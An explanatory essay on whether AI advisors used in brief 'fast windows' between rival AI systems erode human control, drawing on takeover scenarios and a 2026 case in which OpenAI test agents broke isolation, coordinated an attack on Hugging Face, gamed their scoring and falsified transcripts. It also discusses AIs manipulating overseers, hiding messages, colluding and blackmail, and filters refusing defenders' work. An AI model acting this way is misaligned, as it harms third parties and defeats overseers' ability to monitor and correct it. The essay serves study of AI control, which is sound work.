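# Relying on AI advisors to keep pace with rival AI systems

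## What is a fast window, and what would an AI advisor do in one?

Companies and governments are building AI systems that can plan and act with less and less human direction. People who study the risks have asked what would happen if several such systems, or the groups that own them, competed for power. In some of these scenarios, people could not overpower any of the systems but could still affect which one prevailed by acting at the right moment. A *fast window* is a short period in which human action can still change the outcome of such a contest. An *AI advisor* is an AI system that gives a person in authority analysis, options or recommendations, and sometimes carries out the person's choice. The *rival system* is the AI system, or the group operating it, whose conduct that person is trying to assess or influence.

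Nobody has yet observed such a contest between systems too powerful for people to defeat. Writing about it consists of philosophical arguments, scenarios and simple models. The most developed way of reasoning about its timing comes from nuclear safety engineering.

### One dominant power or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human). Writers on AI now call an outcome *unipolar* when one system or its owner holds decisive power, and *multipolar* when several hold comparable power.

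Authors mean different things by "poles". The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on whether to expect a unipolar or multipolar outcome, mean the AI systems themselves. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* applies the same terms to nations that hold AI. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, treats unipolar and multipolar as ends of a spectrum, with a handful of national AI projects somewhere in the middle.

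Researchers disagree about which outcome would be safer. Bostrom says a singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems, but he points out that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a less coordinated world, other states can overtake a failing one, intervene in it or take in the people who leave. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar view with a thought experiment. If each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, a unipolar world has a 10 per cent chance of a good ruler, while in a large multipolar population roughly 10 per cent of the systems will act as humanity's advocates. They tentatively prefer the multipolar world, but warn that persistent war among the systems could leave humanity as a "civilian casualty".

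A system that does not share those values is *misaligned*, meaning that its aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, misalignment could lead a system to give false information, conceal what it has done or resist being shut down. The report gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, which no one had intended, but leaves open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about developers turning their own research over to AI agents, reports that misaligned agents have more recently attempted to hack government websites and outside companies. It adds that models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognising when someone is testing them. Both abilities would make it harder to tell, during a contest,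 which side deserves help.

### Why a conflict might give people an opening

A reader's comment under *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that there is probably some level of capability at which people could neither control nor defeat a superintelligence, but that human support could still decide a conflict between two systems of that level. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the same point by comparison with international relations, where small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. People might support a system by giving it computing power, information or legal permission to act.

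Their draft also contains a model of how such a contest might run. Two power-seeking systems appear one after the other. Let *A* be the time the first needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable the second, *D* the time the second needs to put up a defence, and *L* the lag between them. The first system wins outright if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The defender has to make up its late start as well as build its defence, so the attacker has the advantage in the model. In one illustration, the lag is probably months, while attack and defence each take days. With the probabilities used in that illustration, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92 per cent.

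The model leaves out human attempts to detect and disable the systems, so it cannot give the length of a fast window, but it does suggest an upper limit. Anyone who wants to save the slower system must delay the attack or speed up the defence before the attack succeeds. If attacks take days to prepare, people who notice the preparations have days at most. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that defending becomes more attractive than attacking when there are many systems and none can be sure that it is ahead. A standoff of that sort might give people much longer. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives less reason to expect long standoffs among nations. It argues that a period in which their relative power shifts dramatically cannot last long, because any group that gains a decisive advantage will probably use it to entrench itself.

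People could also act against a system directly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out how a government might respond once an AI system is outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. The first stage is containment, which targets what the system needs to keep running: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. Measures against a hostile system range from closer monitoring, through denying it computing power, to shutting down the power supply and accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. Restoring control requires a second stage, because a contained system may have left dormant copies of itself on other devices. If the authorities lifted the containment before removing those copies, they would have to start again. Carrying out a decision would therefore continue well after a data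 centre is shut down.

Conflict between AI systems does not guarantee people any such chance. If the systems bargain with each other, there may be no split to exploit. If they do fight and both are misaligned, one may confront humans early to gain an advantage over the other, a possibility that *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises. Weakening one system also does not necessarily return power to the public. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a government can gain control at its people's expense, and that several parties can lose control at the same time. Gruetzemacher adds that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, which would leave them no time to use the opening.

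### The jobs an advisor can take on

Suppose one of two rival AI systems has just lost a large data centre and now depends on a second one that a government can switch off. An AI advisor to that government could do five jobs.

An AI advisor could detect the opening by noticing from network traffic and electricity use that the dependence has arisen. It could analyse how soon the system will find replacement capacity, what that system is likely to do if the power fails, and how much the other system stands to gain. It could list options, such as cutting the power, offering continued access in return for concessions, or doing nothing. It could recommend one of them, and it could carry out the choice by sending orders to the operators, closing network routes and confirming that the machines have stopped.

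An organisation can automate one of these jobs without the rest. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a scheme, still used by researchers, of four functions that a machine can take over to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Listing options and recommending one both fall under the third function, but it helps to separate them here because a leader who receives four options has a different task from one who receives a single recommendation to accept or refuse. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what the human does and can add coordination work, so an organisation may save less time overall than the machine saves on one step.

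*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review of AI tools for checking hospital patients' drug lists, matches the first three functions to gathering the medication history, finding discrepancies and resolving them. Updating the list or telling the care team belongs to the fourth function, and the review places it outside the core task. Each function can also be automated to different degrees. In *Algorithms in the court*, a study of how fair people find automation in judicial decisions, the lowest level of automated information-gathering has the computer collect material, display it and offer filters. At the highest level, the computer collects, filters and ranks the material without displaying any of it. Either arrangement could be described as an AI that "only gathers the facts". Neither source covers contests between AI systems, but the same terms can easily be applied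 to them.

### The timing condition

Whether people can use a fast window depends on a simple sum:

detection time + analysis time + decision time + execution time ≤ length of the window.

Here, analysis includes listing the options and making any recommendation, and decision time is how long the person in authority takes to choose. Timing starts when the window opens, even if no one has noticed it.

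Nuclear engineers already use a condition of this form. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) general method for analysing human error, an operator's action is feasible when the time available exceeds the time required. The time available runs from the first warning sign until acting no longer helps, and the time required covers detecting the problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and doing it. In a safety analysis that the NRC describes elsewhere, engineers used a computer model of a two-loop pressurised water reactor to find the latest moment at which operators could intervene and still meet the safety criteria. They found that the operators needed less time than they had.

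The method's advice on estimating the time required is relevant to planning for a fast window. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, particularly when the situation is complex. Coordination between teams may be the largest source of uncertainty. Interruptions can lengthen a task by 30 to 100 per cent, not counting the interruption itself. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) cautions that a single figure for the time required can hide the variation between crews and conditions. The NRC's method therefore treats both the time required and the time available as ranges and calculates the probability that time runs short.

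Engineers can calculate how long a reactor's window lasts from the physics of heat and water, but nobody has measured how long a fast window in a contest among AI systems would last. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say they are in no position to assign precise values to the attack, defence and lag times in their own model. Unlike a reactor, a rival system might also speed up because its opponents have started to act.

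The following example is therefore invented, and its figures serve only to show how the condition works. The window lasts 72 hours.

| Step | People alone (hours) | AI does everything but the decision (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | 24 | 1 |
| Analysis | 96 | 2 |
| Decision | 24 | 24 |
| Execution | 48 | 4 |
| Total | 192 | 31 |

People working alone miss the window by 120 hours. Deciding faster would not be enough, because their analysis itself takes longer than the window. With the AI advisor, they finish in 31 hours, including a full day for people to decide.

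An AI that does only some of the steps may not save enough time. If it does only the analysis, the total is 98 hours, which is still too long. If it does detection and analysis, the total is 75 hours, three hours longer than the window. If it does analysis and execution, the total is 54 hours, which leaves a margin of 18. But if interruptions double the time the leader needs to decide, that total rises to 78 hours, which is too long again. On these figures, a government that wanted to keep execution in human hands would have to save time elsewhere, though other figures would give a different answer.

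If the window is only 12 hours, the AI's work still takes seven, which leaves five hours for the human decision instead of 24. A window of seven hours or less leaves no time for a human decision unless someone has made it in advance. The argument that relying on an AI advisor defeats the purpose of acting quickly is strongest in cases like the 12-hour one, where a person still makes the choice but has only five hours to question an analysis that would have taken people four days to produce.

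## Why might using AI advisors defeat the purpose of acting quickly?

In the 12-hour example, the government acts in time only because an AI detects the opening, analyses it and carries out the choice. The *delegation trap* is the argument that help on this scale takes away what the government was trying to protect. People might intervene in a contest among AI systems because they want humans to keep some say in what happens next. If an AI works out what they should do and does it, they may succeed without having had much say themselves. Several authors have argued for parts of this under other names, though most had in mind changes that take longer than hours or days.

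### The argument in six steps

1. Rivalry between AI systems creates openings in which human action can affect which of them prevails.
2. Those openings close at the speed at which the systems plan and act.
3. People without AI help cannot detect, analyse and use an opening that quickly.
4. People who want to use one must therefore let an AI do the analysis, and often the execution too.
5. Whoever does the analysis and execution has *real authority*, meaning effective control over the decision, even if a person keeps *formal authority*, the recognised right to make it.
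6. The resulting action is therefore not an independent human action.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical predictions about how AI systems will behave and how fast people can work. Step 2 would fail, for example, if the systems settled into a long standoff. Step 4 follows only if people have no other way to save time, such as preparing plans in advance or slowing the systems down. Step 5 is partly empirical, because researchers could measure how often leaders reject an advisor's recommendation and what they know when they do. Step 6 is conceptual because it depends on how much help a person can accept before a decision stops being their own, which experiments alone cannot settle.

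Whether delegating to an AI defeats the purpose of acting depends on what the purpose is. If a government cuts the power to a hostile system to keep its hospitals running, and the plan an AI picks keeps them running, the government has what it wanted. The argument applies to people who also want to keep the judgment in human hands, or who need their own judgment to tell whether the plan serves them.

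Even if all six steps hold, they don't show that humans would permanently lose control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a path in which people transfer important authority to AI, their agency erodes, they lose any realistic way to restore it, and the loss becomes permanent. They argue that each of these transitions needs its own evidence. Delegation alone is not enough, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. These safeguards work best when there is time to use them. A hospital that dislikes its scheduling software can replace it next year, but a government whose advisor helped the wrong system win might be unable to reverse the result.

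### An advisor that steers its users

Step 5 is easiest to accept when the advisor is misaligned, because it can then use its analysis to pursue its own aims. In an online discussion of AI takeover, one participant described a scenario in which China, the United States and others each have a misaligned AI. Each AI persuades the people around it to obey by arguing that the other AIs are worse. Most people suspect that their own AI is misaligned too, but they fear the others more and hope theirs will turn out not to be so bad. The AIs fight wars through their host countries until one AI or a coalition of them wins, while their control over people strengthens.

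The participant was thinking of the Spanish conquests in the Americas. The conquistadors fought each other but still won, largely because they recruited local allies, perhaps a hundred warriors for every Spaniard. In Mexico, some people called for all the native peoples to unite against the newcomers, but they remained a minority until it was far too late. An alliance with the Spanish leader Hernán Cortés could look sensible to a people already at odds with the Aztecs. If the comparison holds, many groups could each make a defensible alliance with an AI and together end up under AI control.

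The conquistador precedent doesn't show how likely an AI takeover is. Kokotajlo (2020), whose essay proposed the precedent, warns that he is not a historian and that one set of historical cases proves nothing about AI. Another participant in the online discussion objected that the two sides in Mexico had developed in isolation, which let one get far ahead in technology, while rivals today find it harder to keep big projects secret. The British conquest of India weakens this objection, since it followed more than a century of trade. But for now, people control the hardware and electricity that AI systems run on, an advantage the Aztecs lacked over the Spanish.

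Fear alone could produce this scenario, but a deadline would make it more dangerous. An advisor that reports an opening also reports how long it will last, so a misaligned advisor could understate the time available or invent an opening. In the 12-hour example, the government would have five hours to notice. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects power-seeking systems to manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom and to convince them that an easily accessible off-switch is a needless liability. An advisor could argue against the off-switch very persuasively during an emergency, when switching it off would mean missing the window.

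A government with good reason to trust its advisor would have little to fear from any of this, though other authors think that people would lose agency even then.

### An advisor that does what its users want

Researchers call an AI system *intent-aligned* when its actions and recommendations fit what its users intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that such a system can still reduce people's agency, meaning their power to control their present and future social, political and economic goals. They think the AI's advice shapes what people want, which in turn becomes the target the AI serves, whereas safety researchers often treat human judgment as a fixed standard that the AI has to meet. A system rewarded for satisfying preferences can therefore do well by making those preferences easier to satisfy, even if it never seeks power.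 In their example, an advisor helps someone make repeated choices, and options drop out of consideration until the person is almost certain to pick one particular option.

The paper also contains simulations in which truthful, non-coercive AI agents recommend actions to simulated people. The agents use temporal-difference learning, a method that updates the estimated value of an action using the reward it brings and the estimated value of what comes next. Small chance biases could grow over time. When the agents could affect the simulated people's values, they changed those values drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences. The simulated environments are very simple, and the effect builds up through repetition, whereas a fast window might involve a single recommendation. The simulations are therefore more relevant to a leader who has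 consulted the same advisor for years before a window opens than to the window itself.

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems treat preserving human agency as a separate goal, with a penalty for reducing it. They add that AI systems, rather than humans, must increasingly judge whether an interaction preserves agency. If they are right, a leader in a hurry would need one AI to check whether another AI's analysis had left her with a real choice.

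A leader can also lose control without any change in what she wants. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the US research organisation RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux describes a model he built with the mathematician Alvin Moon. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to track how the numbers of humans and AIs change in "decisive coalitions", the sets of members whose agreement settles a decision. Automation can remove people from a decision altogether, or AIs can in effect join the group that decides. Boudreaux also describes a subtler possibility he calls agenda control, in which humans still cast every vote but an AI determines which options they see.

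The government could cut a system's power, offer the system continued access in return for concessions, or do nothing. If the advisor lists only cutting power and doing nothing, the leader chooses freely between them but may never learn that a bargain was possible. People have time to choose in the 12-hour window, but they may not have time to look for options the advisor left out.

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because people would also override less often if the advice improved. Decision time is easier to interpret, and it is short by definition when people must act quickly.

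Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over decisions for someone who cannot make them well. Once the AI's decisions are reliably better, people can either decide for themselves and get worse results, or submit. This choice would be especially hard for a leader with little time to act, since a worse result might be permanent. Krook's conclusion rests partly on his assumption that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. Someone who rejects that assumption could reasonably accept an AI guardian during an emergency, provided the arrangement ended when the emergency did.

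In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will absorb power rather than grant it to the companies and countries that may expect it to increase their control. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and argues that people cannot control something they can neither understand nor predict. He adds that many of the risks would remain even if developers could make AI reliably do what humans want.

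To be fully in control of an AI system, people need to know what they are asking for, even if the system reliably does what they want. Aguirre expects that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than humans. An advisor that fast could follow every instruction while its users lost track of what their instructions were causing.

### Rivals that delegate more

Hendrycks gives a reason to doubt that much would change if a leader convinced by these arguments refused to delegate. He argues that natural selection can act on AI systems because they vary, later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Competition between the organisations that use them determines which ones spread.

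He illustrates this with a story about ordinary business. Supervisors at first check an AI's work carefully, then remove the checks for efficiency after months or years in which it needs no correction. Companies then set vaguer goals and let their AIs spend company money, direct other AIs, and recruit or dismiss staff. Companies that hold back lose out to less cautious competitors. The same pressure favours AIs with looser rules, since an AI that must only avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it. In this version of the argument, influence shifts to leaders who delegate, even if the advisor never deceives a leader or reshapes her goals.

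Hendrycks's argument, applied to a brief opportunity, implies that a government that declines to act may leave the opportunity to a less cautious rival. But he presents his story as speculative and far from certain, and he proposes regulation and cooperative institutions to counter the competitive pressure. The argument also assumes that delegation gives organisations an advantage. If those that dropped their checks suffered more disasters, competition would favour the careful ones. Selection also needs many rounds. Companies fail every year, but states rarely disappear, and a contest that ended in one decisive victory would leave little time for selection among governments.

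*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and five co-authors, applies a similar idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on people's work and participation. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less need to serve people, who can lose influence without anyone seizing power. This matters to step 1 of the delegation trap as well as step 5. People can influence the outcome of a contest between AI systems only while the systems still need something from them, such as electricity, computing power or legal permission. If societies already relied on AI to supply these things, people might have nothing left to offer when a chance to act came.

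Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that people might not recover from such a loss, because the AIs in control would have to decide to return power, people might no longer have the expertise to take over, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complicated. He is describing a hypothetical end state of the model and does not forecast that societies will reach it.

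### Can people play AI systems off against each other?

All of these versions look less threatening if people can use the AI systems' distrust of one another. Some dictators protect themselves from coups this way, by building an armed force parallel to the regular army and several security agencies that watch each other. Even if every officer wants the dictator gone, each has reason to fear that a colleague will report the first person to suggest a plot. People could likewise have AI systems with different aims monitor each other. A system might find it harder to fake good intentions in front of observers as capable as itself, and people could act on the observers' reports as long as the systems depend on human-run infrastructure.

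Some of the systems might also take humanity's side. According to a comment under *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, misaligned AIs with unrelated goals are misaligned with each other too. Those that partly share human values could naturally form a coalition around those values, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. Human support might then be enough for that coalition to win.

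Rivalry could also make hostile AI systems act too early. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* draws this lesson from Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs, which also inspired the more pessimistic scenario. Cortés was unwilling to wait because another European might conquer them first. The essay argues that the Aztecs could have beaten him if events had gone slightly differently. AIs that feared being overtaken might likewise attack before they were ready, and people might defeat them. But the essay concedes that the Aztecs had no realistic chance in the long run against a determined European campaign, so an early human victory might only gain time.

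Mutual monitoring could slow AI systems down, much as coup-proofing is often said to make armies less effective, and this would tempt governments in an arms race to skimp on it. Monitoring could also use up the short time available to act. If two advisors disagree about whether a rival system is about to attack, someone has to work out which to believe before that time runs out.

The main reply to the hopeful view is that the systems may cooperate with each other too well. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes some technical ways they might do this. Very good reasoners might come to think so similarly that each could predict what the others would do, and so keep to a deal they had never discussed. They might agree to build a joint successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own, and check its code to confirm this. They might also hide messages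 in ordinary text. People could assign another AI to look for these messages, but the first one it found might persuade it to join the other systems.

The essay treats these possibilities as plausible, but its case doesn't depend on them. Its main argument is about how often the parties can talk. For example, two industrial nations that hate each other might be drawn to the land of a pre-industrial tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible and the nation considers it, but the two nations meet many times before her next meeting. They use her offer as a bargaining chip, and the intended victim learns of it and makes a counter-offer better than anything she could propose. The nations can cut her out without any loyalty to each other, because they negotiate faster and know more about each other's interests than she does.

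A commenter on *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, thinks AIs that could coordinate only as well as humans would more likely than not stage a coup together. In the online discussion that included the conquistador comparison, one participant gave a 50 to 90 per cent chance that either one AI, or a group of copies, would be well ahead of the others, or the leading AIs would be similar enough to avoid serious failures to cooperate. Both are personal estimates that nobody has the data to test.

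The tribe story assumes that neither nation cares about the tribe. If one of the AI systems partly shared human values, it would have a reason to bring people into the negotiations, and the counter-offer might not tempt it. Deals between hostile parties can also break down when power shifts quickly, because a party that expects to be stronger soon has little reason to keep to the current terms. The colonial powers talked to each other constantly and still fought wars. A joint successor would address the problem of shifting power, but only if the systems could verify each other's goals. People therefore have the best chance of exploiting a rivalry when the systems can't yet do this and at least one of them has some concern for human interests.

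People could try to overcome the communication gap by having an AI negotiate for them at the other systems' speed. That AI would then receive the counter-offers and decide which ones to report back.

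## Where do people already need AI to follow what other AI systems do?

The delegation trap depends on people being too slow without AI help. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do it. Both companies and a team of outside researchers then investigated. They needed AI for some of that work and did the rest at human speed.

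### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents that joined the attack seem to have wanted information about how the test would score them.

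The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity inside the company's systems, and staff began shutting the test down. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. People at the two companies compared what they had found, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and METR both published reports on 26 August.

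### Which steps were too slow?

OpenAI's report gives the times of the main events, so the timing condition can be applied to a real case. If the window is the period in which OpenAI could still have prevented the break-in, it opened just after midnight on 8 July, when agents first reached the internet in that round of testing. It closed about 77 hours later, early on 11 July, when confidential data was first obtained from a Hugging Face server.

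The alert that led to a response came from OpenAI's monitoring tool 276 hours after the window opened. Staff then took about six hours to investigate and begin stopping the test. OpenAI has since expanded its AI monitoring of the reasoning that agents write down as they work, and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The second column below assumes an alert exactly 24 hours before the break-in.

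| Step | What happened (hours) | With an AI alert a day before the break-in (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | 276 | 53 |
| Analysis, decision and first steps to stop the test | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 282 | 59 |

OpenAI missed the window by 205 hours, almost entirely because it noticed too late. With the earlier alert, people could have made the decision themselves and had 18 hours to spare.

That estimate comes from the company whose safeguards failed, and it assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, which they had not always done. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, and responders correctly traced it to agents taking the same test and communicating through a shared server. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline,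 made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Two weeks passed between the June decision and the break-in, so lack of time doesn't explain the failure. The timing condition measures only time, so it can't capture a decision that people make in good time but get wrong.

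### Reading 70,000 messages

The investigation afterwards gives much stronger evidence that people need AI. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

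The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, then rated the passages they found and wrote summaries. They often managed other agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. METR thinks a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

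People read many of the messages themselves, along with excerpts from the transcripts, but an AI had usually picked the excerpts. The most convincing checks compared the AI's results with information from another source. For example, the AI helped reconstruct when each agent had taken each action, and METR compared 20 of these times with OpenAI's records. The reconstructed times were accurate to within a few seconds or minutes.

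Another check showed that METR's transcripts were incomplete. METR picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the transcript each came from. The researchers had only about 285 transcripts then, and the AI found the source of just three of the 15 messages about the attack. A larger test by OpenAI suggested that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, and when METR repeated the check with a new sample, the AI identified a likely author for 99 of the 100 messages.

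The AI's interpretation of the agents' motives was harder to check. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI to look again, the second AI suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, since other agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either AI was lying, but it could not rule out deception by its AI readers. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

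The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Some agents had learned to make the record show one command while they ran another, to fool the program they thought would score them. An AI search for deception missed this. METR came across it in follow-up work and ran a dedicated search, which found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, but missed others. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organisations mean different logs.

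The AI readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the three researchers could absorb. For instance, they did not have time to go through much of what the final search found about agents evading security monitoring. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors.

A leader making decisions while events moved quickly would usually be in a worse position than METR. She could not go back twice for more data, and she would rarely be able to read a rival system's private reasoning. It would be much easier for her to check an advisor's claim that a data centre had lost power than its claim about what the rival intended to do next. But she would need to know about two systems' intentions if she had to decide which of them to support.

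### Defending against a fast attack

Hugging Face had to act during the attack. Starting on a Saturday, the agents went from running commands on one of the company's servers to having administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. This is close to the 12-hour window in the earlier example, where people had five hours to decide.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorted through security alerts, and that connections between the alerts revealed the intrusion. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions to establish what the attackers had done, which credentials they had touched and which activity was a decoy. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

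Hugging Face says AI let it match the attackers' speed, but it does not describe how anyone checked the AI's analysis. The attackers had copied private source code before the company cut them off on 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that some of the delay came from getting a person's attention over a weekend, which a better on-call rota could help with as much as a better model.

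Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. METR's researchers ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without those filters. In an emergency, such a refusal would delay anyone relying on an AI advisor. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready on one's own equipment beforehand.

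### Rating AI research with AI

AI could also help people follow other AI systems when there is no emergency. For example, a developer could have its own models rate how much of its research is now led by AI.

A government trying to judge how fast that developer was advancing would want the figure, but it would be relying on the developer's AI to grade work by the same family of models. That calls for caution, because METR's AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. If the developer's models similarly overrated each other's work, the figure would be too high. A constant bias would not by itself produce a steep rise over several months, but a change in how the models applied the ratings might.

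In a case like this, people would have time to check the result. They could rate a sample of the same work by hand, ask another company's model to repeat the exercise, and argue about what counts as leading a project. Using AI to review a large amount of material is much less risky when nobody has to act on the result that day.

### Reading the evidence and choosing the response

OpenAI's staff began stopping the test within six hours of the alert on 19 July, about ten days before the outside researchers started having AI go through the transcripts. The staff could see that the test should stop without knowing why the agents had attacked. Hugging Face could likewise replace its credentials and rebuild its servers without knowing whose agents had broken in. OpenAI took longer over other decisions, and did not stop all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack until 25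 July. People at both companies needed AI to understand what a large number of agents had done, but not to decide how to respond.

OpenAI's new monitoring arrangements mostly preserve that division. AI examines the agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff decide, following a rule that other people wrote in advance. But OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when staff do not respond quickly, which would leave the decision to software in those cases.

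A rule of this kind is reasonable because a company loses little by pausing a test for a false alarm. A government deciding whether to cut the power to one of two rival systems has no such safe default. Cutting it could let the other system win, and so could waiting for people to check the analysis. The government might have to choose based only on the AI's account, even if it had asked the AI only to read the evidence.

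## Does the faster side win, so that leaders must delegate?

A government that had to act on an AI's account of a crisis might justify doing so by arguing that a slower government would lose. If the faster side wins, and people without AI are always slower than people with it, leaders have to delegate. Armed forces have discussed a version of this argument for decades, usually in terms of the OODA loop, a model of how people make decisions in a conflict. The argument is strong for a ship's crew facing incoming missiles, but much weaker for a political leader deciding which of two rival AI systems to support.

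### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described combat as a contest in which each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts (the OODA loop). In a dogfight, each pilot sees where the other is, works out what the movement means, picks a manoeuvre and flies it. A pilot who completes the loop sooner changes the situation before the other has finished, so the slower pilot keeps reacting to positions the faster one has already left. Boyd thought an army could do the same to a slower opponent until the opponent could no longer cope.

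Boyd did not think speed was enough. In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026), a new edition of a briefing from 1987, he calls orientation the most important part of the loop, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. People orient themselves using their culture, past experience and what is happening around them. Boyd warns that rapid action without harmony leads to confusion and eventually chaos. He uses "harmony" to mean that people who have shared the same experiences read a situation in similar ways and can act together without waiting for instructions.

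He also criticised the US armed forces for buying more sensors, computers and displays in response to failures such as the evacuation of Saigon. One of his examples of good command is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who spent most of the 1967 war visiting his units and also listened to their radio traffic. Listening in once let him correct an entirely false picture of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters, whereas faster reporting would only have brought him that picture sooner.

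Much of this was lost as the idea spread. Robert Polk, a US Army major, found in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* that most of the US services adopted only the four steps in their doctrine, while the Marine Corps adopted more. But even Charles Krulak, a Marine general quoted in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, summed up the lesson as "compressing time". After the 1991 Gulf War, commanders and news presenters credited the American victory to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle", according to the editor's introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). People can easily take that phrase to mean that the quicker side wins.

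### Hyperwar

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain took the emphasis on speed much further in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They define *hyperwar* as conflict in which humans are almost entirely absent from decision-making in the OODA loop, so responses are nearly instantaneous. People give broad instructions, and machines then plan, act and adapt, making thousands of decisions with no further input. Machines don't tire, and software is easy to copy, so a commander could have almost unlimited decision-making capacity. Allen and Husain also expect an advantage from doing many things at once. A small force that machines coordinate perfectly could overwhelm part of a larger one before reinforcements arrived.

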